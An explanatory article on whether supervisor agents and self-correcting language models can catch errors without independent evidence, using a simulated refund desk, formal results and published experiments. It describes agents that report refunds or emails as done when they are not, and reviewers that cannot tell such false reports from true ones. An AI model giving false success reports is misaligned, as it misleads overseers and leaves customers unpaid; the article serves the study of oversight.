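# Self-correction with and without outside evidence, and when a supervisor agent catches errors

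## What self-correction and supervisor agents are

In self-correction, a language model reviews its own answer and revises it. A supervisor agent is a model that checks another model's work. Developers use both because language models make mistakes, often in fluent and confident prose, and a person cannot read everything they produce. Some reviewing models have only the text, while others can run a test, search documents or open the database that the work should have changed.

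### The agent loop and the report

A language model takes in text and produces text, so by itself it cannot move money or open a file. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in software that can. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this software an agent harness. The harness gives the model a list of tools, which are programs the model can ask it to run. When the model writes a tool call (the tool's name and its arguments), the harness runs the tool, adds the response to the model's text and lets the model continue. The loop usually ends when the model writes an ordinary message instead of another call. During the loop, the model learns about the outside world only through the tools' responses.

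A simple example is the simulated refund desk in Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* (2026), which has seven tools and a written procedure. The agent must identify the customer, find the order and the policy that covers the item, and establish that a refund is due before it moves any money. It then refunds the authorised sum, or escalates the case if no refund is due, and its reply may contain only what the tool responses support. An agent can announce a refund without issuing it. Banerjee's *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents* describes a conversation that ends with a satisfied customer and an open invoice because the model never called the refund tool. Banerjee adds that, with identical code and prompts, a model may call the tool on one run and only announce the refund on the next.

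A supervisor agent, or managing agent, is a language-model agent that assigns work to other agents and accepts, rejects or combines what they return. A subordinate agent does the assigned work and reports back. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, describes how this works. The supervisor calls the subordinate as a tool. Ordinarily it passes down only a prompt, so the prompt has to include the order number if the subordinate needs it. The subordinate then works in its own conversation. Its tool calls and their responses stay in a separate file, and only its final message returns to the supervisor. Anthropic lists this as a benefit, since a subordinate can read dozens of files without filling the supervisor's limited working text. Subordinates can also delegate, by default down to three layers, so a supervisor may end up reading a report that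 rests on other reports.

In the refund case the supervisor gets back one line: "Refund issued, customer notified."

That line is the report, the subordinate's own account of what it did and achieved. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) break a report into checkable claims. The refund report contains two, and either can be false without the other. The second claim resembles a case in *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent runs, in which the mail tool returns a connection timeout and the agent then tells the user that the email has gone out to all participants. Yang and colleagues explain that people rarely follow each action an agent takes, and agents that pick up the work later depend on records of what came before, so the report often becomes the main account of the job.

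Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term false success for cases where an agent says a task is done but the state of the system shows that it is not. Advani contrasts this with honest failure, in which the agent admits that it could not finish. A supervisor can act on that admission, whereas a false success looks like a finished job.

The delegation software does little to separate the two. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) distinguishes coordination contracts from verification contracts. The software that runs a group of agents checks that each one followed the protocol and reached a declared end state, but not that the output is correct. For instance, Anthropic's toolkit marks a subordinate's output as partial when the subordinate runs out of its allotted turns. The mark is useful, and the subordinate doesn't set it, but it records how the run ended and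 gives no information about the customer's $40.

### Where the feedback comes from

In intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews and revises its own answer with no information beyond the question and that answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) defined the term in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They used three prompts, asking the model to answer, then criticise its answer, then answer again with the criticism in view. One of their review prompts included the instruction "Review the answer carefully and report any serious problems you find."

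Suppose the shop keeps a 15 percent restocking fee, and the model calculates that the shop owes the customer $36 on her $40 order. If the model rechecks its arithmetic and finds that the fee is $6 and the refund should be $34, the correction is intrinsic, because it uses no new information. External feedback is information from outside the model that bears on the answer, such as a test result, a retrieved document or a tool's output. The model gets external feedback if it runs a calculator, or if it opens the policy page and finds that the fee does not apply to damaged goods. Rereading can expose a mistake in the steps, but a model with the wrong policy in memory will probably rely on that same memory the second time.

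Researchers also distinguish self-correction by the source of the feedback because otherwise they cannot tell what they have measured. If a model fixes its program after seeing a failed test, the improvement is partly due to the test. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, note that such gains do not necessarily show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. The distinction matters in practice because self-correction without feedback has often failed.

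Oracle labels cause more confusion than ordinary tools. Some experimenters use an oracle label, the known correct answer, to tell the model when to stop revising. If the loop stops as soon as the answer matches the label, a right answer can never become wrong, and each revision gives the model another try at a question it got wrong. Nobody has the label outside the laboratory, and as Huang and colleagues remark, someone who already had the answer would have little reason to ask the model.

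A second model fits awkwardly into this scheme. Huang and colleagues count feedback from other models as external, along with feedback from humans and tools, so any feedback a supervisor gives its subordinate is external. But a supervisor that has read only "Refund issued, customer notified" knows no more about what happened to the customer's money than that report says, though it may reason better than the subordinate or know more about refund law. For supervision, the useful distinction is narrower. Independent evidence is evidence whose content the subordinate's report does not determine. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrows a similar test from auditing, where the records that can support a claim include at least one that the audited party does not write.

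### Four things a supervisor might look at

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) uses the word "view" for the part of a run that a reviewer receives. A supervisor given the refund report could have any of four views.

| What the supervisor looks at | In the refund case | Who produces it | Independent of the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report alone | "Refund issued, customer notified" | The subordinate | No |
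| The logged trajectory | The refund call, its arguments and the payment system's response | The harness | Yes for calls and responses; no for the subordinate's own remarks, or for a summary it writes |
| The live environment state | The payment ledger and the mail server's delivery log | The payment system and the mail server | Yes, if the supervisor reads them itself |
| A test the supervisor runs | A new eligibility request on the same order, which should now fail | The shop's system, in response to the supervisor | Yes, if the supervisor also chose the test |

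A supervisor that sees only the subordinate's report can still catch some errors. It can notice contradictions, and it can compare the report with the request it handed down to find omissions, such as a return label that the customer asked for and the report doesn't mention. But it can't tell whether "refund issued" is true, because the report would read the same either way.

The trajectory is the software's log of an agent's actions and the responses it received. In Mohammadi's notation, each step consists of a thought, a tool call and an observation (the tool's response), and the run ends with a final reply. The call and the observation come through the harness, but the thought and the reply are the agent's own words. A supervisor that relies on "refund confirmed" in a thought is therefore relying on the agent's own claim. *VeriCUA* (2026), a system for checking agents that operate a computer,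 builds this distinction into its rules. A file read or a database query can provide "attested" evidence, while the agent's completion message is "asserted" evidence, which may guide further inspection but cannot by itself mark a requirement as met.

A subordinate's own summary of its trajectory is not independent evidence. "I called the refund tool and it returned success" resembles a log entry, but an agent that misreports the refund can misreport the call as easily. The same is true of test output that a subordinate pastes into its message. Even a genuine log has limits. Zhao points out that a signature authenticates the entries in a log without showing that every action was logged. The log also records only what the payment system returned at the time of the call, and a refund accepted at noon may still fail overnight.

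Environment state is what is true in the system after the work, such as the contents of a database or a file. Anthropic's guide to evaluation calls this the "outcome". When an agent announces a flight booking, for example, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The supervisor has to check a record's contents as well as its existence. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) defines success as a condition that the state must meet in full. For an invoice, the row must exist, and its number and amount must match what the agent set out to record. A supervisor that checked only whether a refund row existed would pass a $4 refund on the $40 order. Banerjee would also have the supervisor check that nothing else changed, since an agent can refund the right invoice but also alter another customer's record.

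Some database records are an agent's report on its own work. Advani describes AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps in which the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a status field when it stops, while separate tests check what changed. A support ticket that the subordinate has marked as resolved is also a self-report, whereas the ledger entry comes from the payment system.

The state also doesn't contain everything in the trajectory. In Mohammadi's leading example, the agent refunds the correct amount without making the required eligibility check. The ledger and the reply are both correct, and only the log shows the missing step. Some facts aren't in any of the records. The mail server's records can show that a message left, and perhaps that it arrived, but not that the customer read it. *Veritas* (2026), a system in which a model writes the checks for agent tasks, includes an instruction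 to check only what the available evidence can show and not to invent criteria for the rest.

In a test, the supervisor makes the system do something and observes the response. In programming, this usually means running the code on inputs the supervisor picked. If the supervisor only runs tests that the subordinate wrote, the result is real, but the code and the tests may share the same misunderstanding. Tests can also do damage. If a supervisor checks the refund by trying to issue it again, a desk without safeguards may pay the customer twice.

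Access to these views depends on permissions as well as design. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes direct inspection of an outcome depend on the delegator's capability, tools and authority. Under the delegation rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that delegate work, subordinates inherit their parent's tools and workspace permissions by default, which suggests that the parent could often have inspected the outcome itself. Longer chains are harder to verify. If A delegates to B and B to C, *Intelligent AI Delegation* treats verification as recursive, with a check needed at each link.

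### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The claim at issue is that a supervisor agent needs independent evidence, meaning evidence its subordinate did not supply, to catch the subordinate's errors. In the strong form, a supervisor without independent evidence does not catch errors, however able the model. In the weak form, a supervisor catches many more errors with independent evidence than without it. The strong form makes evidence necessary but not sufficient, so a supervisor that can see the ledger and still approves a missing refund is not a counterexample to it. Many such supervisors would count against the weak form.

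Measuring how well a reviewer catches errors takes two numbers. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong work that the reviewer accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct work that it flags. Suppose subordinates report 100 refunds as done, but 20 of them are not. A supervisor that accepts 5 of those 20 has a false-acceptance rate of 25 percent. If it also flags 8 of the 80 refunds that were done, its false-alarm rate is 10 percent. Neither number means much alone, since a supervisor that rejected everything would be useless but have a false-acceptance rate of zero.

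Formal argument bears mostly on the strong form, because it can prove that no reviewer, however capable, can distinguish two cases that look identical to it. Experiments can refute the strong form with a single clean counterexample, such as a supervisor that reads "15 percent fee on $40, so $36 refunded" and catches the mistake by arithmetic alone. The strong form is therefore most plausible for claims about what happened in the world, such as whether money moved, and least plausible for reasoning that the subordinate has written out.

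The weak form is a matter of quantity, so testing it needs a controlled comparison in which the model, the work and the instructions stay the same and only the access changes. This is hard to arrange. Mohammadi cautions that two of the judges in *trajectory-judge*, one reading only the reply and the other checking each step, differ in their instructions as well as in what they see, and ran a further comparison to separate the two effects. Huang and colleagues similarly argue that a method that calls the model several times should be compared with another that makes the same number of calls, since otherwise the gain may come from the extra tries.

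Accounts of built systems provide less direct evidence about the weak form. They can show that a supervisor is able to collect its own evidence and what resources that takes, but a team that ships such a system has little reason to run it without that evidence. Observing agents in use captures errors they really make, but only those that somebody notices. Yang and colleagues drew one of their collections from conversations in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the fault, so it could not include a false report that no user questioned.

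## What a review can add: the formal argument

A reviewer's verdict depends on what the reviewer reads and what it already knew. A few results follow from this by simple algebra, and they limit how much any reviewer can add, however capable it is. Experiments are needed to show how close real models come to that limit.

### When true and false reports read the same

Suppose a supervisor receives the report "Refund issued, customer notified" twice in one morning. The first report is true, but the second is false because the payment system rejected the refund. The supervisor sees the same request and the same report both times, so it has no basis for accepting one and rejecting the other. A language model's verdict may vary between readings because it usually picks words partly at random, but the chance of each verdict is the same for both reports.

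If this supervisor flags 30 percent of such reports, it flags 30 percent of both the false ones and the true ones. Someone who tested it only on false reports would conclude that it catches 30 percent of errors, without seeing that it flags true reports equally often.

Mohammadi formalizes the argument for a judge that reads only the request and the reply. If a fault leaves the reply unchanged, the judge's verdicts have the same distribution on the faulty run as on the clean original. Mohammadi therefore reports paired discrimination, the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on their clean originals, which has an expected value of zero for these faults whatever the model. The subtraction matters because one reply-only judge flagged between 34 and 76 percent of such faults, depending on the type, but flagged just as many of the originals.

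Real reports are rarely identical, so their wording may help a supervisor identify the false ones. Suppose subordinates write the plain sentence after 95 percent of real refunds and 80 percent of failed ones, and otherwise write "Refund submitted, awaiting confirmation." The supervisor does best to flag every hedged report, which catches 20 percent of the failed refunds and wrongly flags 5 percent of the real ones, a gap of 15 percentage points. No reviewer that reads only the reports can widen that gap, because the frequency of each wording differs by only 15 points between real and failed refunds.

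The general result is the data-processing inequality. Let Z be the fact at issue, R the report and V the verdict. If V depends on Z only through R, then

I(Z; V) ≤ I(Z; R)

where I, the mutual information, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, apply the inequality to language models that judge other models' output. In one of their cases, an assistant answered that the passages it had retrieved did not allow it to determine the cost of adding a second floor to a house. That answer is right if the passages contain no figure and wrong if they do. They did, and a judge without the passages approved the answer in all three runs. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), which concerns agents that promise to follow a procedure and then don't, extends the limit to human readers and to models nobody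 has built yet.

The inequality applies again at each further step. *The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies it to debates in which copies of a model read one another's answers and then answer again. If each round depends only on the round before, the expected information about the original evidence cannot grow, and it recovers only when the debate brings the evidence back in. This limit doesn't hold for debaters who reread the evidence every round, but a second supervisor who reads only the first one's approval can't learn more about the refund than the first one knew.

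*Argus* (2026) describes a system that runs long research projects with a manager, a planner, an engineer and a reviewer. It includes a short proof that a process record is at least as useful for making decisions as the final output alone, provided the output is a function of the record. Anyone with the record can then work out the output and do whatever they would have done with the output alone. The record is strictly better for some decision whenever two records end in the same output but call for different next steps. For example, one log might show an accepted refund and another a rejected refund, with both ending in "Refund issued." The proof doesn't rank the log against the payment ledger, because only the ledger shows the overnight failure and only the log shows the eligibility check, so neither is a function of the other.

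A longer report is of limited help because the subordinate writes it before knowing which detail the supervisor will doubt. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) draws on a classical result in which one party holds a table of K yes-or-no entries and the other needs a single entry. If the holder must speak first, the message has to grow in proportion to K to be reliable. If the other party first names the entry, the question takes about log₂ K bits and the reply takes one. For a table of 1,024 entries, that is 11 bits in total, compared with a message on the order of a thousand bits. A supervisor with access to the ledger can likewise look up a single order. It could ask the subordinate instead, but the answer would again be the subordinate's own account.

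### How much better the accepted work is

*Argus* also has a formula for the quality of the work that gets through a review. Let p be the share of submitted work that is correct, α the share of correct work that the reviewer accepts, and β its false-acceptance rate. The share of accepted work that is correct is then

pα / (pα + (1 − p)β)

If 70 of 100 jobs are correct and a reviewer accepts 90 percent of correct work, it passes 63 correct jobs. If it also accepts 90 percent of the wrong ones, it passes 27 wrong jobs, and 63 of the 90 accepted jobs are correct. That is 70 percent, the same as before the review. If it accepts only 20 percent of the wrong ones, it passes 6 wrong jobs, and 63 of the 69 accepted jobs are correct, or 91 percent.

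The first reviewer has α equal to β, as does any reviewer that cannot tell good work from bad. It sent back seven good jobs, and its rejections did not improve the accepted work. Review improves the accepted work only if α is greater than β.

The formula is simpler in odds: the odds that accepted work is correct are the odds before review multiplied by α/β. In the example, α/β is 4.5, so review raises the odds from 70:30 to 10.5:1, or about 91 percent. A reviewer that accepts 45 percent of correct work and 10 percent of wrong work has the same ratio and reaches the same 91 percent, but it also rejects more than half of the correct work. A supervisor can therefore always look strict, and sometimes look accurate, by rejecting a lot.

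The share of jobs that are correct before review also matters. If subordinates get 95 of 100 jobs right, a reviewer with α = 0.9 and β = 0.2 raises the share correct among accepted jobs to almost 99 percent, but about 70 percent of the jobs it flags are also correct. If they get only 30 of 100 right, 66 percent of the jobs the same reviewer accepts are correct.

Rejected work usually goes back for another attempt. If each new attempt is again correct 70 percent of the time, independently of the last, and the subordinate keeps trying until the reviewer accepts, then all 100 jobs get done, 91 of them correctly, and each job takes about 1.45 attempts on average. With the blind reviewer, each job takes 1.1 attempts on average and 70 are correct. Independence is a generous assumption, because a subordinate that misread the returns policy will probably misread it again. After a few rejections it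 may also find a wording that gets past the reviewer, which raises β.

### What revision gains and loses

In self-correction the reviewer replaces the answer, so a mistaken review can spoil a correct answer. Accuracy after revision equals accuracy before, plus the share of answers that went from wrong to right, minus the share that went from right to wrong. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science questions, five models that reviewed their own answers improved 233 and worsened 342, for a net loss of 2.1 percent. In about 70 percent of the spoiled cases, the model had identified a problem that did not exist.

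Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, express the same sum in rates. Their confidence level, CL, is the chance that a right answer stays right, and their critique score, CS, is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. If Acc₁ is accuracy before revision and Acc₂ accuracy after it,

Acc₂ = Acc₁ × CL + (1 − Acc₁) × CS

Two of their results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, illustrate this. The models are now old, but the arithmetic still holds. Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, first got 710 of every 1,000 questions right. On review it changed 59 of those to wrong answers and corrected 130 of the 290 it had got wrong, bringing its total to 781. GPT-4 Turbo first got 936 right. On review it changed 30 of those to wrong answers and corrected 15 of the 64 it had got wrong, bringing its total down to 921.

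GPT-4 Turbo was about seven times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, compared with about five times for Llama. Its accuracy still fell because it started with almost fifteen right answers for every wrong one. Revision raises accuracy only if the ratio of the repair rate to the spoiling rate exceeds the ratio of right to wrong initial answers, so a model that starts out more accurate needs a more discriminating self-review.

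The worst case is a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose it gets 70 of 100 answers right, then changes a fifth of its right answers and a fifth of its wrong ones. That loses 14 right answers. It also changes 6 of the 30 wrong answers, and even if half of the new answers are right, it gains only 3, so it ends with 59 right.

A sterner prompt doesn't solve this. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues told Llama3-8B-Instruct to look for mistakes, the average share of wrong answers it fixed across three test sets rose from 29 to 49 percent, but the share of right answers it kept fell from 91 to 68 percent. A prompt that encouraged confidence in the first answer had the opposite effect on both. The prompts changed how readily the model revised its answers, but neither gave it new information for judging them.

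Several rounds of revision lead to a fixed point. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show that if CL and CS stay the same from round to round, accuracy approaches

CS / (1 − CL + CS)

wherever it began. They compared the predicted curve with five actual rounds, using eight models and eight datasets, and found a close match, although constant rates are a simplification. With GPT-4 Turbo's rates on GSM8K, the fixed point is about 88 percent. That is below the model's first-attempt accuracy, so further rounds would make it worse.

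If an oracle label stops the loop once the answer is correct, CL is 1 and the fixed point is 100 percent. Even if the model repaired only one in ten wrong answers per round, accuracy would rise from 70 to 96 percent in twenty rounds, but the label alone would be identifying which answers are wrong.

### Several workers and one hub

A supervisor with several subordinates has a further problem, since one bad part can ruin the whole job. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, a preprint that compares agent systems with gene networks, models this in its Theorem 4. There are n workers, each with its own subtask and a chance p of getting it wrong, and the job fails if any error survives into the final result. Without a check, the chance of failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding a hub that catches a share d of the errors reduces it to

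1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

Dividing by p gives the failure rate relative to a single agent's, which Banu calls the error amplification factor. This factor is at most n(1 − d). The numbers below are for four workers and an error rate of 10 percent.

| Share of errors the hub catches (d) | Chance that the job fails | Failure relative to one agent | Upper bound, n(1 − d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.4% | 3.4 | 4 |
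| 0.5 | 18.5% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.74 | 10.0% | 1.0 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | 3.9% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A hub that catches half of all errors still leaves the team almost twice as likely to fail as a single agent. The hub has to catch about three quarters of errors for the team to do better than the single agent.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages teams. It assumes that one agent does the whole job with the same 10 percent error rate that each worker has on a quarter of it. If the single agent also had to get four parts right, at 10 percent each, it would fail 34.4 percent of the time, and the unchecked team would be no worse. The right baseline depends on whether splitting the work makes each piece easier. Banu also cautions against treating amplification factors measured on real teams as estimates of n or d.

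More importantly for supervision, the theorem takes d as given. Banu's hub detects errors by comparing the workers' outputs with each other and with the original task, so d covers only errors that show up in such a comparison. If a hub can't tell good parts from bad and flags half of all parts, it will flag half of the errors. But if it sends the flagged parts back for a fresh attempt, a tenth of the new parts will be wrong, and so will a tenth of the parts it let through. The final error rate is still 10 percent, so d is effectively zero.

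The derivation also assumes that errors are independent. The bound n(1 − d) holds even if workers' errors are correlated, provided that each error has the same chance of getting past the hub. If all four workers always fail together, the job fails 10 percent of the time and the amplification factor is 1. Shared errors are harder for the hub to catch, however. When all four workers misunderstand the returns policy in the same way, their outputs agree and the hub finds no inconsistency, so d falls in the cases where a high d is most needed.

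Correlation between a worker's errors and its reviewer's oversights is worse. In Banu's Theorem 2, a bad result gets out only if the worker errs and the reviewer misses the error. If each has a 10 percent chance and the two are independent, that happens 1 percent of the time. If ρ is the correlation between them, the chance becomes

p² + ρp(1 − p)

which is 2.8 percent at ρ = 0.2, 5.5 percent at ρ = 0.5, and the full 10 percent at ρ = 1, where the reviewer adds nothing. Two copies of one model, with the same prompt and the same sources, are likely to have a high ρ. Nor does separate development guarantee a low one. Banu cites Knight and Leveson's finding that independently developed versions of a program failed on the same inputs substantially more often than independent errors would predict.

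Differences in task difficulty alone can produce this effect. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) points out that models all do well on easy questions and all get worse on hard ones, so their errors are correlated over a whole dataset even if they are independent on each question. Suppose half the tasks are easy and neither worker nor reviewer ever fails on them, while on the hard half each fails 20 percent of the time, independently of the other. Each then fails on 10 percent of all tasks, so the independent formula predicts that they fail together on 1 percent. They actually fail together on 4 percent of the hard tasks, which is 2 percent of all tasks.

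### Information and computation

The identical-view argument supports the strong form of the claim about supervisors only where a good situation and a bad one can look the same to the reviewer. A refund report is an example, because the same sentence is true if the payment went through and false if it didn't.

The data-processing inequality sets no useful limit on a review of arithmetic, because the question and the answer together determine whether the answer is right. If the question is what remains of $40 after a 15 percent fee, $34 is right and $36 is wrong, and no outside evidence could change that. The reviewer already has all the information it needs, though it may lack the ability to work out whether the answer is right.

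That ability is often easier to acquire for checking than for solving. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 work. Logic formulas are the standard example. A formula with 50 true-or-false variables has about a thousand trillion possible assignments, and finding one that satisfies it can be very hard, but checking a proposed assignment takes only one pass through the formula. Stav and colleagues found the largest gains from unaided revision on such formulas. Checking is not always easier, however. A claim that a formula has no satisfying assignment usually comes with no short check, and adding up a column of figures a second time takes as long as the first, so the only benefit is that the second attempt might not repeat the mistake.

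Much of what people call external feedback is computation. If a program's output depends only on its code and input, a reviewer with both already has everything that determines the test result. Running the test is still valuable, since language models are unreliable at working out what a long program does without running it, but a perfect reasoner would not need it. A reviewer cannot work out a ledger entry by reasoning about the subordinate's report, however. The same is true of the output of a program that calls a payment service, since it depends on how the service responds.

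What a supervisor remembers from training lies somewhere between outside evidence and no evidence. Kumar and colleagues describe a judge's knowledge of the world as a partial and unreliable second channel, alongside the text it reads. A supervisor that learned a country's consumer law in training can reject a report that misstates it without consulting a document. But this knowledge covers only what was true and recorded before training ended, so it doesn't include whether this customer's refund went through this morning, and it may be out of date about the shop's policy.

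Adding a detail to a report, such as a transaction number after "Refund issued", makes it more convincing, but the detail helps the supervisor tell true reports from false ones only if false reports include it less often or the supervisor can look it up. If a subordinate invents transaction numbers as readily as it copies real ones, and the supervisor can't look them up, α and β rise together and the accepted work gets no better.

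So the strong form is wrong in general. It holds for errors that leave no trace in anything the supervisor reads or remembers. These are mostly errors about events and states in the world, such as whether money moved, whether a message arrived or what a file now contains. When the question itself contains enough information to settle a claim, independent evidence is helpful, sometimes very helpful, but not necessary.

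A supervisor can check some claims in a report by reasoning alone, but it needs outside evidence for others. In "15 percent fee applied, $34 refunded", it can check the subtraction itself, but it needs the ledger to know whether the shop paid the refund, and some record of the returned item to know whether the fee was due.

An agent can also have the information it needs and fail to use it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* separates sufficiency, whether a message contains enough to answer the question, from utilization, whether the recipient uses it correctly. If the message is sufficient and the recipient still gets the answer wrong, missing evidence alone can't explain the error. Similarly, *Argus* qualifies its proof about process records by noting that a raw log can be too long, stale or contradictory to use efficiently. The same distinction applies when a model fails to correct its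 own answer to a school maths problem. The question contained everything the model needed, so the failure is evidence about its ability to check and doesn't show what a supervisor could do with access to the ledger.

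## Experiments in which a model corrects itself without outside feedback

Since 2023 researchers have tested how often models find and fix their own mistakes without outside help. Early results were mostly bad. Newer results are mixed and depend on the task, the model and the wording of the request to revise.

### The 2023 experiments

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, on the GSM8K word problems, CommonSenseQA and HotpotQA. CommonSenseQA contains everyday multiple-choice questions with five options. HotpotQA contains questions that combine several facts, which the models had to answer from memory. Each model went through the three-step prompt (answer, criticise, answer again) for up to two rounds. They also ran a version that used the correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right.

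| Model and question set | First answer | Two rounds, no label | Up to two rounds, label ends the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

Without the label, accuracy fell in all six cases. Some of the drops are small. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per set (100 for HotpotQA), so its drop on GSM8K is a net loss of 13 questions. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is far too large to be noise. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that set often look somewhat relevant, so asking the model to reconsider can push it towards one of them.

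Two earlier studies, by Kim and colleagues and by Shinn and colleagues, had reported large gains from self-correction, and Huang's group traced those gains to the use of the answer label. On CommonSenseQA, such a gain requires little skill. Once the label has marked an answer as wrong, one of the other four options must be right. Two random guesses among those four would find it half the time, which would raise accuracy from 75.8 to about 88 percent, close to the 89.7 percent that GPT-3.5 reached with the label.

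The same paper reran a debate method in which three copies of GPT-3.5 answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. Debate was more accurate than a single answer but less accurate than a majority vote among the same number of independent answers. On GSM8K, a single answer reached 76.7 percent. One round of debate, which uses six responses, reached 83.2 percent, and a vote among six answers reached 85.3 percent. With nine responses, debate reached 83.0 percent and voting reached 88.2 percent.

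Huang and colleagues found another flaw in Self-Refine, a method by Madaan and colleagues in which a model repeatedly critiques and rewrites its output. On a constrained-writing test, the revision prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt. Madaan's group had reported that revision raised the score from 44 to 67 points, and a rerun gave a rise from 53 to 61. When Huang's group put the full description into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

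Kamoi and colleagues (2024) extended this criticism in a survey. According to Stav and colleagues, the survey argues that the literature often overstates self-correction because of impractical set-ups and unfair evaluations. Stav's group therefore checked that their own revision prompts added no task information, labels, outside feedback or constraints that the first prompt lacked. Together with Huang's point about the number of model calls, this gives a reasonable standard for a fair test: the loop uses no labels, the first prompt is as informative as the revision prompt, and the baseline gets as many calls as the loop. Few of the newer studies meet all three conditions.

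### Finding an error and fixing it

To correct itself, a model has to notice an error and then produce something better. Tyen and colleagues (2023) studied these abilities separately in *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them!* and found that models were weaker at finding errors than at correcting them.

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected only 10.1 percent of its own errors but corrected 29.1 percent of them, which is possible because a model can solve a problem again and get it right without identifying the mistake. When the experimenters gave the model its own guess about the error's location as a hint, the share it corrected fell to 12.8 percent, and GPT-3.5's fell from 26.8 to 15.5 percent. Knowing an error's location may help, but a wrong guess makes a correction less likely.

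The same paper reports that its most accurate model, a DeepSeek model that was right 94 percent of the time, corrected the smallest share of its errors, 16.7 percent. A strong model's remaining errors may be the hard ones. The low rate may also rest on very few cases, since the model makes six errors per hundred questions and 16.7 percent is one in six. Several rounds of reflection raised Claude's correction rate to 60.8 percent, but that rate counts only answers that were wrong at first, so it leaves out any right answers that the same rounds made wrong.

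Small models seem to struggle to write useful hints for themselves, even when they are shown the right answer. *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) tested eight open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic and logic questions. When a model got a question wrong, it was shown its reasoning, its wrong answer and the correct one, and asked to write a hint that didn't reveal the answer. It then tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, even though it could not fall, because models retried only the questions they had got wrong. Manual inspection found that many hints were too general or contradicted themselves. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains.

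The paper argues that a model that fails when given the answer will also fail without it. This is plausible but not certain. Writing a hint that helps without giving the answer away is a teaching skill, and on the last attempt the model sees the question and the hint but not its earlier working. A model might therefore fail this test and still catch a slip when it rereads its own steps. The paper also acknowledges that its result covers only small models.

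### Which tasks benefit

The most favourable evidence for unaided revision comes from the June 2026 paper by Stav and colleagues. They tested five models: Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini Pro (version 3 on some tests and 2.5 on others, because Google withdrew the earlier endpoint midway). They used six benchmarks. One asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logic formula. BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) is a collection of reasoning tasks with multiple-choice or short free answers. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions, of which they used only the text questions with multiple-choice answers. The other three are the word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames.

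Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on the logic formulas from 75.6 to 93.6 percent and Mistral Large's from 34.6 to 65.0 percent. On average across the five models, it removed about two thirds of the errors. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, Haiku's accuracy fell from 35.0 to 34.5 percent and Mistral's from 27.8 to 26.5 percent, while DeepSeek and Flash Lite gained about four and six points. The next table gives the share of all questions on which revision turned a wrong answer right, and then the share on which it turned a right answer wrong.

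| Model | Logic formulas | BBEH, short answer | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 / 2.1 | 12.7 / 4.1 | 8.5 / 9.8 | 9.0 / 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 9.9 / 6.8 | 12.8 / 13.3 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 14.1 / 2.4 | 7.0 / 3.3 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 / 0.4 | 14.8 / 9.6 | 15.5 / 9.8 | 15.5 / 8.5 |
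| Gemini Pro | 3.0 / 0.0 | 1.8 / 0.4 | 4.0 / 2.9 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

The logic formulas stand out because revision almost never turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Every formula had a solution, so a quick check would confirm a correct answer, and the model had no reason to change it. Multiple-choice questions often have no such check.

The gains on Humanity's Last Exam are harder to interpret. Haiku first answered 11 percent of the questions correctly, but revision made the answers wrong for 8.5 of those 11 percentage points. It also corrected about 12 percent of the wrong answers, which is close to Haiku's success rate on the first attempt. That looks more like answering again from scratch than like finding errors. Haiku's net gain of 2.5 points was not statistically significant.

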